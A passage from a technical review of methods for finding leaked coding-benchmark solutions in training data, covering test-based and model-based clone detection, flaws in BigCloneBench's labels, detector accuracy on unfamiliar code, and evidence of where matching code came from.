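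COSAL's first result was correct for 58% of queries on 43,146 AtCoder files, compared with 40% without running any code and 42% using outputs alone. Adding outputs barely changed the results on BigCloneBench, where so few files would run.

Another way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to start with a language model. *HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) had a model classify 751 pairs of Python functions, then ran the pairs it classified as non-clones on inputs the model had written. With GPT-4o-mini, recall rose from 6% to 81%, but only about half of the flagged pairs were true clones. One likely reason is that HyClone requires only 80% of the outputs to match, so two unrelated functions that nearly always return `False` would count as clones.

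### The benchmark's tests as a detector

A leak search has an advantage over general clone detection because each benchmark task comes with tests. A searcher can take a function from the corpus, add a wrapper that gives the function each test's input and converts its output, and flag the function if it passes every test. For a Java function, the searcher first translates the tests into Java.

Suppose the MBPP task has the test shown earlier and two more like it, with the lists `[2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]` and `[1, 2, 3]`. This function gives the right answer to all three, even though it checks whether a list is in strictly increasing order:

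```python
def strictly_increasing(values):
    return all(a < b for a, b in zip(values, values[1:]))
```

The table compares it with the five copies, the look-alike and a function that reports whether a list has duplicates. The last column shows an extra test.

| Function | `[1, 5, 7, 9]` | `[2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | Passes all three? | `[3, 1, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | True | False | True | – | True |
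| Each of the five copies | True | False | True | yes | True |
| Look-alike | True | True | True | no | True |
| Strictly increasing | True | False | True | yes | False |
| Has duplicates | False | True | False | no | False |

The tests find all five copies, including the sorting version and the Java translation, and they reject the look-alike. But they accept the wrong program because all three lists happen to be in ascending order, and one unsorted list is enough to show that it is wrong.

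The searcher can create more tests as needed by running the reference solution on new inputs. *HELO-APR* (2026) describes this method for checking translated programs. A language model writes the inputs, the original program supplies the expected outputs, and the translation must reproduce them. The tests must also cover more than 90% of the original's lines and branches. That requirement would not have helped here, because the three MBPP tests already cover every line of the reference solution.

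The last function in the table has the opposite problem. It could consist of the line `return len(data) != len(set(data))`, which reveals the whole method but fails every test because it returns true when it should return false, and vice versa. For yes-or-no tasks, a searcher could also flag functions that are wrong every time, but this would still miss copies with an ordinary mistake.

Wrong programs can pass tests written for their own task. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 12 of 164 deliberately broken HumanEval programs pass the released tests. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), 216 repaired programs had passed their tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, but four of them failed a contest site's full test suite. Most of the functions run in a corpus search were never attempts at the task, but there are so many of them that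 even a low pass rate would produce a lot of false matches. For example, if an MBPP task expects `True` or `False`, a function that returned one of them at random would pass all three tests one time in eight.

The code-review paper also found that 17 of HumanEval's reference solutions fail stronger tests. A copy of a faulty solution would still give the same results as the original on extra tests, but an independent, correct solution might not. In the paper's MBPP data, the released checking code never called the tests, so 252 broken programs passed, and none of them passed once the tests ran. Anyone searching for leaked solutions can catch this kind of error by trying the test wrapper on a program known to be wrong before trusting its results.

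*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) describes a search in the other direction, which ran benchmark solutions on the training data's tests. To remove problems in the TACO benchmark from training data based on CodeContests, another collection of contest problems, the researchers used embeddings to find pairs of problems with similar descriptions. They then ran five TACO solutions on the CodeContests tests and removed the problem if any solution passed, which flagged 288 of 7,238 problems. The method needed no wrappers because solutions on both sides read and print text in the same format, but it works only if the training data comes with tests.

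### Getting corpus code to run

Most code in a training corpus cannot run as is, and missing dependencies are probably the largest obstacle. When Mathew and Stolee tried three complete open-source libraries instead of isolated files, about 68% of the Java classes and all the Python classes ran. *RepoST* (2025) avoids building whole projects by copying a function and the local code it needs into a separate script. For its training set, *RepoST* extracted 17,448 candidate functions from 851 GitHub projects, before checking which of the resulting scripts ran.

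A corpus function may expect an array, a string of digits or an object that stores the list, so the wrapper has to convert the test input without solving any part of the task. If it sorted the list first, for example, the strictly increasing function would become a correct solution to the MBPP task. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* deals with this by setting the conversions for each task in advance.

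Some fragments do not compile as they stand. A wrapper can add the class and imports that the Java copy lacks. Other code needs an old version of its language. For example, Python programs that call `xrange` need Python 2, because Python 3 removed that function. A file that ends mid-function may be impossible to repair.

Unknown code can also delete files, contact other computers or run forever. A searcher has to run it in an isolated environment with no network access and strict limits on time and memory.

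Contest solutions usually read from standard input and print their answer instead of taking arguments and returning a value. To test one on the MBPP task, the searcher has to guess whether it reads the length of the list first, and whether it prints `True`, `YES` or 1. SLACC's snippets can avoid this problem, because the code between reading the input and printing the answer can become a separate function.

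If code still will not run, *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* recommends a verdict of "unclear". Recording such code as clean would understate the contamination.

Developers have nevertheless run corpus code on a large scale for another purpose, to teach models how programs behave. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) reports more than 1.5 million runs of Python functions. For *CWM* (2025), Meta's researchers recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions, using inputs from a language model and an automatic input generator. They also built over 35,000 container images, each with a ready-to-run copy of a software project, partly by reusing the projects' own automated build instructions.

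A developer with records like these could look for leaks without running the corpus code again, by running each reference solution on the inputs recorded for a function of the same type and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. This would work only if different functions returned different outputs on at least some of those inputs. For example, if none of the recorded lists had repeats, a function that checks that a list has no repeats would match one that always returns `True`.

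## How accurate are clone detectors on code they were not built for?

Published scores for semantic clone detectors often exceed 0.9 out of 1. Most of these scores come from tests on code very similar to the detector's training data, and the most widely used test set has labels that are mostly wrong for this purpose. On unfamiliar code, several of these detectors do no better than random guessing. Newer embedding models and language models do much better, but mainly on pairs that are easy to tell apart.

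### Why the test set decides the score

Most papers report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. Recall depends on the true pairs in the test set, but precision also depends on the false pairs, which the researchers have to choose.

Suppose a detector compares masked syntax trees, as Dolos does, and flags any similarity above 0.7. Of the four Python copies of the MBPP solution, it finds the reformatted, renamed and edited ones but misses the sorting version, so its recall is 0.75. If the test set also has four unrelated functions, the detector flags none of them and its F1 is 0.86. If the test set instead has four look-alikes with the same structure as the original, the detector flags them all, and the same detector's precision falls to 3/7 and its F1 to 0.55.

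A tool that simply flagged all eight functions would score 0.67 on either test. An F1 near 0.67 on a balanced test set, one with as many false pairs as true ones, is therefore no evidence of skill. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) exposes such cases:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of true pairs that the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of false pairs that it flags, and TN is the number it does not flag. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The detector in the example scores 0.77 against unrelated functions and −0.38 against look-alikes.

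Researchers also often choose the similarity threshold that scores best on the test set itself, but someone searching a corpus has no labels to tune on. For one embedding model, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that the best threshold was 0.26 on one test set and at least 0.53 on another. A fixed threshold of 0.5 still worked well on all six of their carefully built sets. But using 0.19, the best threshold for a seventh set, lowered the MCC on solutions from Google's Code Jam contest from 0.94 to 0.31.

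### How BigCloneBench pairs its methods

That seventh set was BigCloneBench, which Svajlenko and colleagues introduced in 2014 to measure the recall of conventional detectors. It has more than eight million pairs of methods (Java's term for functions) from open-source projects. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, its makers labelled the pairs by first choosing 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and writing at least one example method for each. They then searched the projects for methods that contained likely terms, and people judged whether each method performed the task. For 88% of the methods, only one person made that judgment.

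The makers paired every method accepted for a task with every other and labelled all the pairs as clones, without anyone judging the individual pairs. For file copying, six examples and 3,084 accepted methods gave 4,772,505 pairs.

Two methods that perform the same task are not necessarily clones, because the judges accepted methods that also did other things. For example, they accepted a method that uploads a file to a server as both copying a file and connecting to a server. BigCloneBench therefore labels it a clone of a method whose only line calls a library function to copy a file.

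The makers then sorted the pairs by how much of their text matched. About 95% share less than half of their lines or tokens and fall into a class called Weakly Type-3/Type-4. Many researchers have used this class to test semantic detection, though the makers did not intend it for that.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 pairs from the class, chosen at random within each task. They accepted a pair as clones only if the shared task was the main purpose of both methods. By this definition, they estimate that 93.9% of the class is mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). The estimate would still be 84.4% if every pair on which they first disagreed counted as a clone. They accepted only 10 of the 211 file-copying pairs and none of the 44 file-zipping pairs. Both researchers found that 219 of the 779 methods in the sample did not perform their labelled task at all. In one pair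 labelled as matrix transposition, one method computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

A looser definition of a clone might suit a leak search better, because a model can still learn a benchmark solution from a long method that contains it as one small step. BigCloneBench's labels come closer to this definition. But a task such as "copies a file" is so broad that two methods can both perform it without sharing any code or approach. Methods that never perform their labeled task are also mislabeled even under the looser definition.

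A poor detector can also easily score well on BigCloneBench. Only about 3% of the benchmark's labelled pairs are non-clones, so a tool that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 0.98. A detector that recognised only code that copies files would find about 55% of the weakly similar clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also cite a 2022 experiment in which a simple linear model that used only names did about as well as leading neural detectors. The neural detectors' F1 scores fell by 16% to 27% when the experimenters masked the names. Renaming is the easiest way to disguise a leaked solution, so a detector that relies on names is a poor choice for finding one.

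Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and judged that the mislabelling could weaken the claims of 128 of them. They do not criticise using BigCloneBench to test Type-1 to Type-3 detection, the purpose its makers designed it for.

### Pairs that nobody labelled

BigCloneBench labels a pair as a non-clone only if it combines an example method with a method that the judges rejected for the same task. It does not label pairs of rejected methods, since they may be clones of each other, or pairs of methods accepted for different tasks.

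Neural detectors usually need many non-clones for training, and several research teams got them by treating all pairs from different tasks as non-clones. But tasks overlap. For example, copying a directory involves copying its files, and at least 77 of the methods accepted for the directory task call a method named `copyFile`. CodeXGLUE, a popular collection of tests for code models, includes a version of BigCloneBench with 1.17 million non-clones, compared with about 259,000 in the original. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no explanation for the extra ones, but they did find pairs from different tasks among them. Some of these pairs may be true clones, and a detector trained on them would learn to reject similar matches.

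Someone testing a leak detector could easily make the same mistake by using random files from the corpus as non-matches. This assumes that none of the files contains a copy of the solution, which is what the search is meant to test.

### Tasks missing from the training data

Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, tested detectors on tasks that were not in their training data. They chose three detectors that had scored between 94 and 98 out of 100 on BigCloneBench, in tests where the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. The three were CodeBERT, which processes a program as text; ASTNN, which processes pieces of the program's syntax tree; and CodeGrid, which lays the program's tokens out on a grid and processes them like an image.

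The researchers made a balanced version of BigCloneBench with 200 pairs for each of 23 tasks, then trained each detector on 22 tasks and tested it on the one left out. They also trained the detectors on all 23 tasks and tested them on the Java part of SemanticCloneBench. Its clones are pairs of answers to the same Stack Overflow question, and the researchers made non-clones by pairing answers to different questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of pairs classified correctly.

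| Detector | Tasks seen in training | One task left out | SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 49.8 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 48.7 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 51.0 |
| Flagging every pair | – | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Kitsios and colleagues report that F1 fell by an average of 31 points across their tests. That average understates how poorly the detectors did in the last column, SemanticCloneBench, where all three were right about as often as random guessing would be. Detectors trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on BigCloneBench did no better, classifying 51% to 52% of pairs correctly.

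The way the detectors were trained explains part of the failure. CodeBERT classified 84.8% of the SemanticCloneBench pairs correctly when contrastive training, which C4 also uses, replaced its final classifier and the training data stayed the same. ASTNN improved to 62.3%, but CodeGrid hardly changed.

In one test, the contrastive version of ASTNN had a lower F1 than the original. The researchers examined 37 file-copying pairs labeled as clones that the original had accepted and the contrastive version had rejected. By the stricter definition, 33 of them were not clones, so correctly rejecting them had lowered the contrastive version's F1.

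Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024), in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*, also trained detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on SemanticCloneBench. F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.56 for CodeBERT, from 0.94 to 0.49 for ASTNN and from 0.95 to 0.68 for a graph matching network. The published precision and recall imply that CodeBERT classified about 63% of pairs correctly, ASTNN 59% and the graph matching network 57%. The graph matching network therefore had the lowest accuracy of the three, although Pinku et al. conclude that it is the most robust. Its precision was 0.54, compared with the 0.50 that flagging every pair as a clone would give.

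The same three detectors scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on SemanticCloneBench when Pinku and colleagues trained them on part of it and tested them on the rest, so the benchmark is not unusually hard. C4, the contrastive cross-language detector, also did worse on unfamiliar code. After training on contest solutions, it scored 0.92 on other contest solutions in several languages and 0.96 on those in Java and Python alone, but 0.66 on SemanticCloneBench. CLCDSA, the older detector based on nine counts, scored only 0.62 on the contest solutions in several languages and 0.23 on SemanticCloneBench.

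### Prompted language models

A language model can detect clones without being trained on them, so its accuracy falls less on unfamiliar tasks. Kitsios and colleagues showed Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 one example of a clone and one of a non-clone before asking them to classify each of 404 pairs from BigCloneBench. When the examples came from a different task than the pair being classified, F1 fell by only three points on average, to between 0.59 and 0.68. But even with examples from the same task, no model scored above 0.70. On solutions to programming exercises in C, the models scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

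*An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap between collections. The main test set has 700 clones and 700 non-clones in Java, taken from solutions to 14 contest problems in the CodeNet collection. The clones are spread evenly across levels of textual similarity, from almost no shared text to nearly identical programs. In one prompt, the researchers asked the models whether two programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs. In three other, differently worded prompts, they asked whether the programs are clones. The table gives F1 scores.

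| Model | Same problem, inputs and outputs? | Best clone prompt | Worst clone prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4o | 0.899 | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.832 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.474 | 0.934 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.548 | 0.758 | 0.730 |

Changing the prompt greatly affected the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, in opposite directions, but had much less effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. The three OpenAI models made almost no false matches with any prompt. Their lower scores came from missed clones. For example, GPT-4o-mini found 71% of the clones with the first prompt but less than a quarter with the others. Scores were similar for pairs in C, C++ and Python.

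No model reached perfect recall with the first prompt, even on pairs that were identical once names were masked. Zhu and colleagues suggest that different function names may have led the models to reject some of these pairs. In a leak search, a token or tree method can find such renamed copies with very little computation, so a language model isn't needed for them.

Asking the same question five times rarely changed the OpenAI models' answers, but at least 40% of Llama's answers had changed by the fifth attempt. The effect on F1 was small for every model because the changes largely cancelled out. These changes matter more when the searcher has to decide about a single file.

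o3-mini's F1 was on average 0.52 lower on BigCloneBench pairs than on contest programs with the same spread of textual similarity. Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on contest programs does not carry over to open-source software. Mislabeled pairs in BigCloneBench could also explain the drop. Of 420 pairs labeled as clones with a textual similarity below 0.6, o3-mini accepted at most 17, or 4%, even with the best prompt for each similarity range. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that only about 6% of the benchmark's weakly similar pairs are real clones. The two studies measure similarity differently, but o3-mini may well have been right to reject nearly all of these pairs.

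For the same reason, the low scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o on BigCloneBench are a poor measure of their ability. GPT-4o agreed with the two researchers on 394 of the 406 pairs they had checked by hand. But most of those pairs were non-clones, so rejecting every pair would have matched their answers on 379.

### Programs in two languages

Moumoula and colleagues took 3,000 cross-language clone pairs and 3,000 non-clone pairs from each of two collections. XLCoST has short programs from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and CodeNet has harder contest problems. With the better of the two simple prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 of 0.98 on XLCoST but only 0.82 on CodeNet. The researchers attribute the gap to difficulty but also suspect that the XLCoST programs were in the model's training data. The other four models, Llama 2, Falcon, StarChat and StarCoder2, each had a best F1 between 0.43 and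 0.58 on CodeNet.

The table compares GPT-3.5 with methods based on embeddings. The F1 scores average the results for clones and non-clones, except in the last row, which gives F1 for clones only.

| Method | F1 on CodeNet pairs | Trained on other pairs from the set? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, better prompt | 0.82 | no |
| OpenAI embeddings, cosine above 0.5 | 0.78 | no |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 0.92 | yes |
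| GraphCodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.97 | yes |
| OpenAI embeddings with a classifier | 0.99 | yes |
| Seven newer embedding models, cosine | 0.98 to 1.00 | only the threshold |

Moumoula and colleagues conclude that embeddings suit this task better than prompting. But they trained their embedding-based classifier on nine-tenths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, whereas GPT-3.5 saw no examples. Without that training, the same embeddings did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT were also tested on an easier set, limited to short programs in languages they supported.

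The last row is stronger evidence for embeddings. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul ran the seven models on the same pairs without training a classifier. They chose each model's best threshold on the test set, but one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 0.96 with the threshold fixed at 0.5. All seven scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on a balanced version of BigCloneBench, as we would expect if most of its clones are mislabelled.

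With the better prompt, GPT-3.5's average F1 on the CodeNet pairs was between 0.78 and 0.86 for every language paired with Java. It was 0.81 for OCaml, whose style is far from Java's, which is mildly encouraging for finding solutions translated into less common languages.

These non-clones include few near misses, so a detector that recognised only a program's general topic might do very well on this test.

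### A detector trained without non-clones

In *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (September 2026), Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues train only on clones, which avoids the problem of choosing non-clones. A network trained only to match clones could succeed by giving every program the same embedding, so the loss has three parts. The first draws the two embeddings of a clone pair together, the second penalises any number in the embedding that barely varies between programs, and the third penalises numbers that duplicate each other's information. The researchers apply the loss at every layer, weighting layer l of L by (l/L)² so that later layers count more.

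The detector was tested on two collections. GPTCloneBench contains code from Stack Overflow that GPT-3 rewrote in the same language. Kamino contains 78,771 clone pairs, produced by language models that rewrote solutions from the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. It includes only rewrites that passed the tests and differed enough in their text. These rewrites closely resemble the leaks that can enter a corpus through synthetic training data.

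| Test set | CodeBERT with contrastive training, F1 | New detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCloneBench, C# | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| GPTCloneBench, Java | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPTCloneBench, Python | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPTCloneBench, C | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Kamino, Python | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Both detectors had trained on other parts of the same collections, so these scores are for familiar kinds of code. The researchers also chose the best threshold separately for each language, and for CodeBERT it ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. The layered design may not explain the improvement, since a version that used only the last layer did slightly better on C# and Java. A network trained without non-clones also gets no examples of code that looks like the original but should be kept apart from it.

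Marchezan and colleagues report that their detector did significantly better than GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5, and about as well as a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These models are all small, and even Qwen3.5, the newest, has fewer than ten billion parameters. The researchers asked the models whether two functions were "Type-IV (semantic) clones" and told them not to explain their answers. Since the wording of the question had such large effects on earlier models, this comparison is weak evidence against language models in general. Leading models have also improved a great deal since o3-mini and o4-mini, so they would probably miss fewer equivalent Python programs than the 20% that Sun and colleagues measured for o4-mini.

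GPTCloneBench can be a misleading training set for a leak detector. Besides semantic clones, it has pairs labelled "false semantic", which are clones that share too much text to count as Type-4. Pinku and colleagues used these pairs as negative examples, and CodeBERT learned to separate the two groups with an F1 of 0.99. A search that used this detector would reject renamed copies of a solution, which are among the clearest leaks.

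### From contest pairs to leaked solutions

Two contest solutions to the same problem, like a benchmark solution and its leaked copy, do the same job but may look quite different. The contest pair may be harder to detect, because contestants usually write their programs independently, while someone who translates or edits a reference solution tends to keep its steps. A detector's recall on contest pairs could therefore underestimate its recall on copied solutions of similar length.

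Coding-benchmark solutions, however, are often much shorter than the programs used to test clone detectors. The programs in the Java and Python contest set that Pinku and colleagues used average 68 lines, and those in SemanticCloneBench average 17, while the median MBPP solution has five lines. Moumoula and colleagues chose the most complex programs available, and Kitsios and colleagues exclude short programming idioms from their definition of a clone. A short function gives a detector less to recognise, and more unrelated functions will resemble it by chance.

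Precision is much less likely to carry over. In a test set, a random non-clone for the MBPP solution might be a program that finds the shortest route through a maze, which almost any detector would reject. A training corpus has many short functions that take a list and return `True` or `False`, and the detector has to reject nearly all of them. True matches are also far rarer in a corpus than in a balanced test set, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false matches than true ones.

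A searcher can get a more relevant estimate by building a test set from the benchmark. Each true pair would match a reference solution with a renamed, rewritten or translated version of it. Each false pair would match a reference solution with one of the functions in the corpus that the detector ranks closest to it, after someone has checked that the function is not a copy. The searcher should set the threshold on some tasks and measure the score on others.

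Combining tests with human review can make the labels more reliable. FEMPD, for example, is a collection of 1,342 pairs of Java methods. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the two methods in each pair pass each other's tests, and three people have confirmed that they are equivalent. A searcher could likewise run the benchmark's tests on the closest functions and have people read only the doubtful cases.

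## When is a match not a leak?

A clone detector can flag two programs that give different answers, or two that give the same answers but were written independently. Neither match shows that a benchmark solution leaked. A searcher can also miss a real leak, because a program that fails all of a benchmark's tests can still teach a model the solution. A searcher therefore has to consider where a program came from and what a model could learn from it, as well as what it computes.

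### The same formula with a different result

One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the reference solution computes `(4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r`. Spiesberger and colleagues found the following function in Olmo 3's training data, and their language model judge labelled it "equivalent" to the MBPP item.

```c
double VolSphere(double x){
    return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);
}
```

For a radius of 3, the Python function returns 113.10 and this one returns 84.82. In C and similar languages, dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so `4/3` is 1 and the result is always a quarter too small. Python 2 does the same, so the reference solution would also return 84.82 in that version. Comparing the text cannot reveal the error, because `(4/3)` looks the same in both programs.

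Languages also compute remainders of negative numbers differently. In Python, `-7 % 2` is 1, so the condition `n % 2 == 1` correctly identifies −7 as odd. In Java, the remainder is −1, so the same condition is false.

Semantic clones can also return different results for large numbers. Pinku and colleagues illustrate semantic clones with three factorial functions: a Java loop, a recursive Java function and a recursive Python function. All three agree from 1 to 20. The factorial of 21 is too large for Java's 64-bit integers, so both Java functions return a negative number, while Python returns the correct value. At 0, the Java loop returns 1, the recursive Java function returns 0, and the Python function calls itself until it crashes. Most people would still call the three functions clones, and a leak search should treat them as clones too.

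Changing one operator can create a look-alike within the same language. If `a < b` becomes `a <= b` in the function that checks for a strictly increasing list, the function also accepts `[1, 1, 2]`. The two versions share 27 of their 28 tokens. SourcererCC ignores operators, so it would give them a perfect score, as would a tree comparison that records only the kind of each node.

Programs can also look alike because they share routine code. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows two functions with a Levenshtein similarity of 80 out of 100. One checks whether a word has an even number of letters (`len(word) % 2 == 0`), and the other checks whether a dictionary is empty (`d == {}`). Both then return `True` if the condition holds and `False` otherwise. With ordinary indentation, the three lines after the condition make up more than half of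 each function's characters, but they don't depend on what the function checks.

Embeddings have a similar weakness because each one summarises a whole program, so a single edit usually changes it very little. Training can make this worse, since many embedding models learn to match code with a description of its task, and a program with one wrong sign still fits its description better than nearly all other code does. Unless the training data includes near misses, as it did for Tikhonov and colleagues, the model has little opportunity to learn the difference. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The typical cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 to 0.99 across several code models.

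### Can detectors notice a small edit?

*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tests whether embedding models can pick out a correct program from near copies. It covers 939 Python tasks, each with a correct function and, with one exception, four faulty versions. Each faulty version has one targeted edit, such as a wrong comparison sign or two swapped arguments, and fails at least one test. Kapoor and Khan pooled all 4,694 functions and searched them using each task's description.

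The best model, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, always ranked the correct function in the top ten, but ranked it first for only 33.1% of the tasks. Ordering the right group of five at random would put it first 20% of the time. For the four leading models, between 91.5% and 99.4% of the wrong first results were faulty versions of the right function. Overall, faulty versions outranked the correct one 44.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The rate was highest for wrong comparison signs (48.0%) and lowest for missing checks of special cases (39.3%).

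Kapoor and Khan point out that these figures apply only when near copies are present, and they do not estimate how often that happens. The results are fairly encouraging for a leak search, because the embeddings reliably found the right group of functions, including faulty copies. The embeddings are much less useful for deciding which functions in the group are correct.

The project also had trouble producing look-alikes. In its early rounds, 127 of 400 programs that Claude models had written to be wrong passed all their tests. Anyone who uses a language model to write look-alikes for testing a leak detector should run them against the tests before labelling them.

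Pinku and colleagues tested five trained detectors on edited programs. In some versions they deleted, inserted or altered a line but kept the original labels, so a pair still counted as clones even if the edit had changed what a program did. C4, the detector trained on cross-language pairs, had an F1 of 0.66 before these edits and 0.65 or 0.66 after each one. The researchers call this robustness and conclude that the edits did not significantly change the programs' behaviour.

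The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it measured the detectors' scores, not the programs' outputs. A detector that detected a change in behaviour would have scored worse. The detectors had also scored poorly on the unedited pairs. One of them, ASTNN, improved from 0.49 to 0.73 when the edit inserted a line, which is hard to explain as better recognition of what the programs do.

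*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 language models could tell if two programs were equivalent. Half of the 2,400 pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Kind of pair | Average of 17 models | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Python contest programs, variables renamed | 76.4 | 88.2 |
| Python contest programs, different algorithms | 67.3 | 84.2 |
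| Python contest programs, both changes | 67.0 | 83.2 |
| Assembly code, rewritten by an optimiser | 65.8 | 84.5 |
| C programs, some statements removed | 47.9 | 68.8 |
| Programs for graphics processors, reorganised for speed | 52.4 | 59.0 |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest overall, at 78.0%. All 17 models are now far out of date, so the kinds of mistake they made are more informative than their scores. On the graphics programs, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. The non-equivalent pairs in this group were easier to tell apart because they came from unrelated programs.

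Li and colleagues then created two near misses from a pair that o3-mini had correctly classified as equivalent. Each near miss left out a different one of the two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. Either removal can corrupt the result, but o3-mini still classified both altered programs as equivalent to the original. It corrected both answers after a hint about the missing commands. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a language model, too, can miss a small fault when two programs are similar overall.

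In a leak search, a judge that rejects a heavily restructured program may miss a real copy. Overlooking one missing command usually does little harm, because a program with one fault can still be a copy.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had three developers choose the correct program from pairs in which one was wrong. One task was to extend a string into the shortest possible palindrome, and the wrong program would turn "cata" into "catatac" instead of "catac" because it searched in the wrong direction. The developers chose correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 did not. On another task, all three developers overlooked a requirement that the models noticed, which was to count only lower-case letters. Each correctness comparison took a developer 6.8 minutes on average. At that speed, one person would need about 113 hours to review 1,000 doubtful matches.

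### Wrong programs that give away the answer

The C sphere function fails any test with a radius above zero, so a search that runs code would discard it. But a model that copied its formula into Python 3 would get the right volume, because the error comes from how C divides integers. In that sense, the judge's label was reasonable. Spiesberger and colleagues had told it to compare the tasks and ignore any code.

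A faulty translation of a reference solution is still a leak. Even if the translation swaps `true` and `false`, the model can work out from the task description which to return in each case. Spiesberger and colleagues recognise a similar kind of duplicate, the "logical complement", which is a training item with the opposite question but the same logic.

A training item judged equivalent to a benchmark task can also contain working code that gives a different answer from the benchmark's solution. The same judge marked a training item as equivalent to an MBPP task that asks for a function "to sort a dictionary by value". The training item sorts the dictionary `{'a': 24, 'g': 52, 'l': 12, 'k': 33}` from smallest to largest value, giving l, a, k, g. The MBPP solution uses Python's `most_common`, which puts the largest value first and gives g, k, a, l. Both programs fit the description, which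 doesn't specify an order, but a model that reproduced the training item's code would fail an MBPP test on this dictionary. The judge's instructions were to ignore the code, so it could not be expected to detect the difference.

Tests show how a candidate behaves but cannot determine whether it is a leak. To catch faulty copies, a searcher should keep a candidate that fails the tests if its text or structure is close to the reference solution, then check whether fixing a line or two would make it pass.

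### Two people can write the same function

Short tasks leave a programmer few choices. Comparing `len(data)` with `len(set(data))` is a common way to look for repeats in Python, and many people have surely written it without seeing MBPP. The matching function that Riddell and colleagues found in The Stack, `is_simple(graph)`, may be an example. Its name suggests that the programmer wanted to check whether a graph had any repeated connections. Its Dolos score of 93 shows that the two functions have nearly the same structure, but not that one came from the other.

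*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) makes this argument about whole tasks. Basic exercises, such as computing a sum or an average, appear throughout tutorials and textbooks, so finding one in both a benchmark and a training set does not necessarily mean it leaked. The paper's detector therefore leaves trivial tasks out of its results.

The argument is right about where the code came from. But training a model on `is_simple` exposes it to the answer to the MBPP task, even if the function's author had never heard of MBPP. Excluding trivial tasks would also remove much of MBPP from the search, since beginners can solve most of its problems.

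A searcher who wants to know the origin can ask how much more often a feature would appear in copies than in independent programs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a match is a copy are multiplied by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(feature | copy) / P(feature | independent).

Suppose the odds that a match is a copy are 1 to 100 before the searcher looks at the details. If every copy keeps the comparison with a set, but 30% of independent authors would also use it, finding it raises the odds only to 1 to 30. Suppose also that half of all copies keep both the function name `test_distinct` and the input name `data`, but only one independent author in 1,000 would choose both. Finding both names then multiplies the odds by 500, to about 17 to 1. If the names are missing, the odds only halve, because half of all copies don't keep them either. These numbers are invented, and multiplying the ratios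 is valid only if the features are independent, but the example shows why an unusual name can be much better evidence than a perfect structural match.

### Evidence of where code came from

Renaming and reformatting remove much of this evidence, and so do many detectors. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what 14 embedding models retain about a program, including whether the embeddings could identify its author, which depends on many small habits of naming, formatting and dividing up code. Models that retained more of this style tended to be worse at grouping programs by what they do. The embedding model that is best at finding candidates may therefore be a poor choice for tracing their origin. A searcher could use it to find candidates and then compare the original text, including comments.

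Small oddities can be especially useful evidence of a shared source. The MBPP solution to the duplicates task ends with `return False;`, although Python does not need the semicolon. A corpus function with a semicolon in the same place is more likely to share a source with MBPP than one without it.

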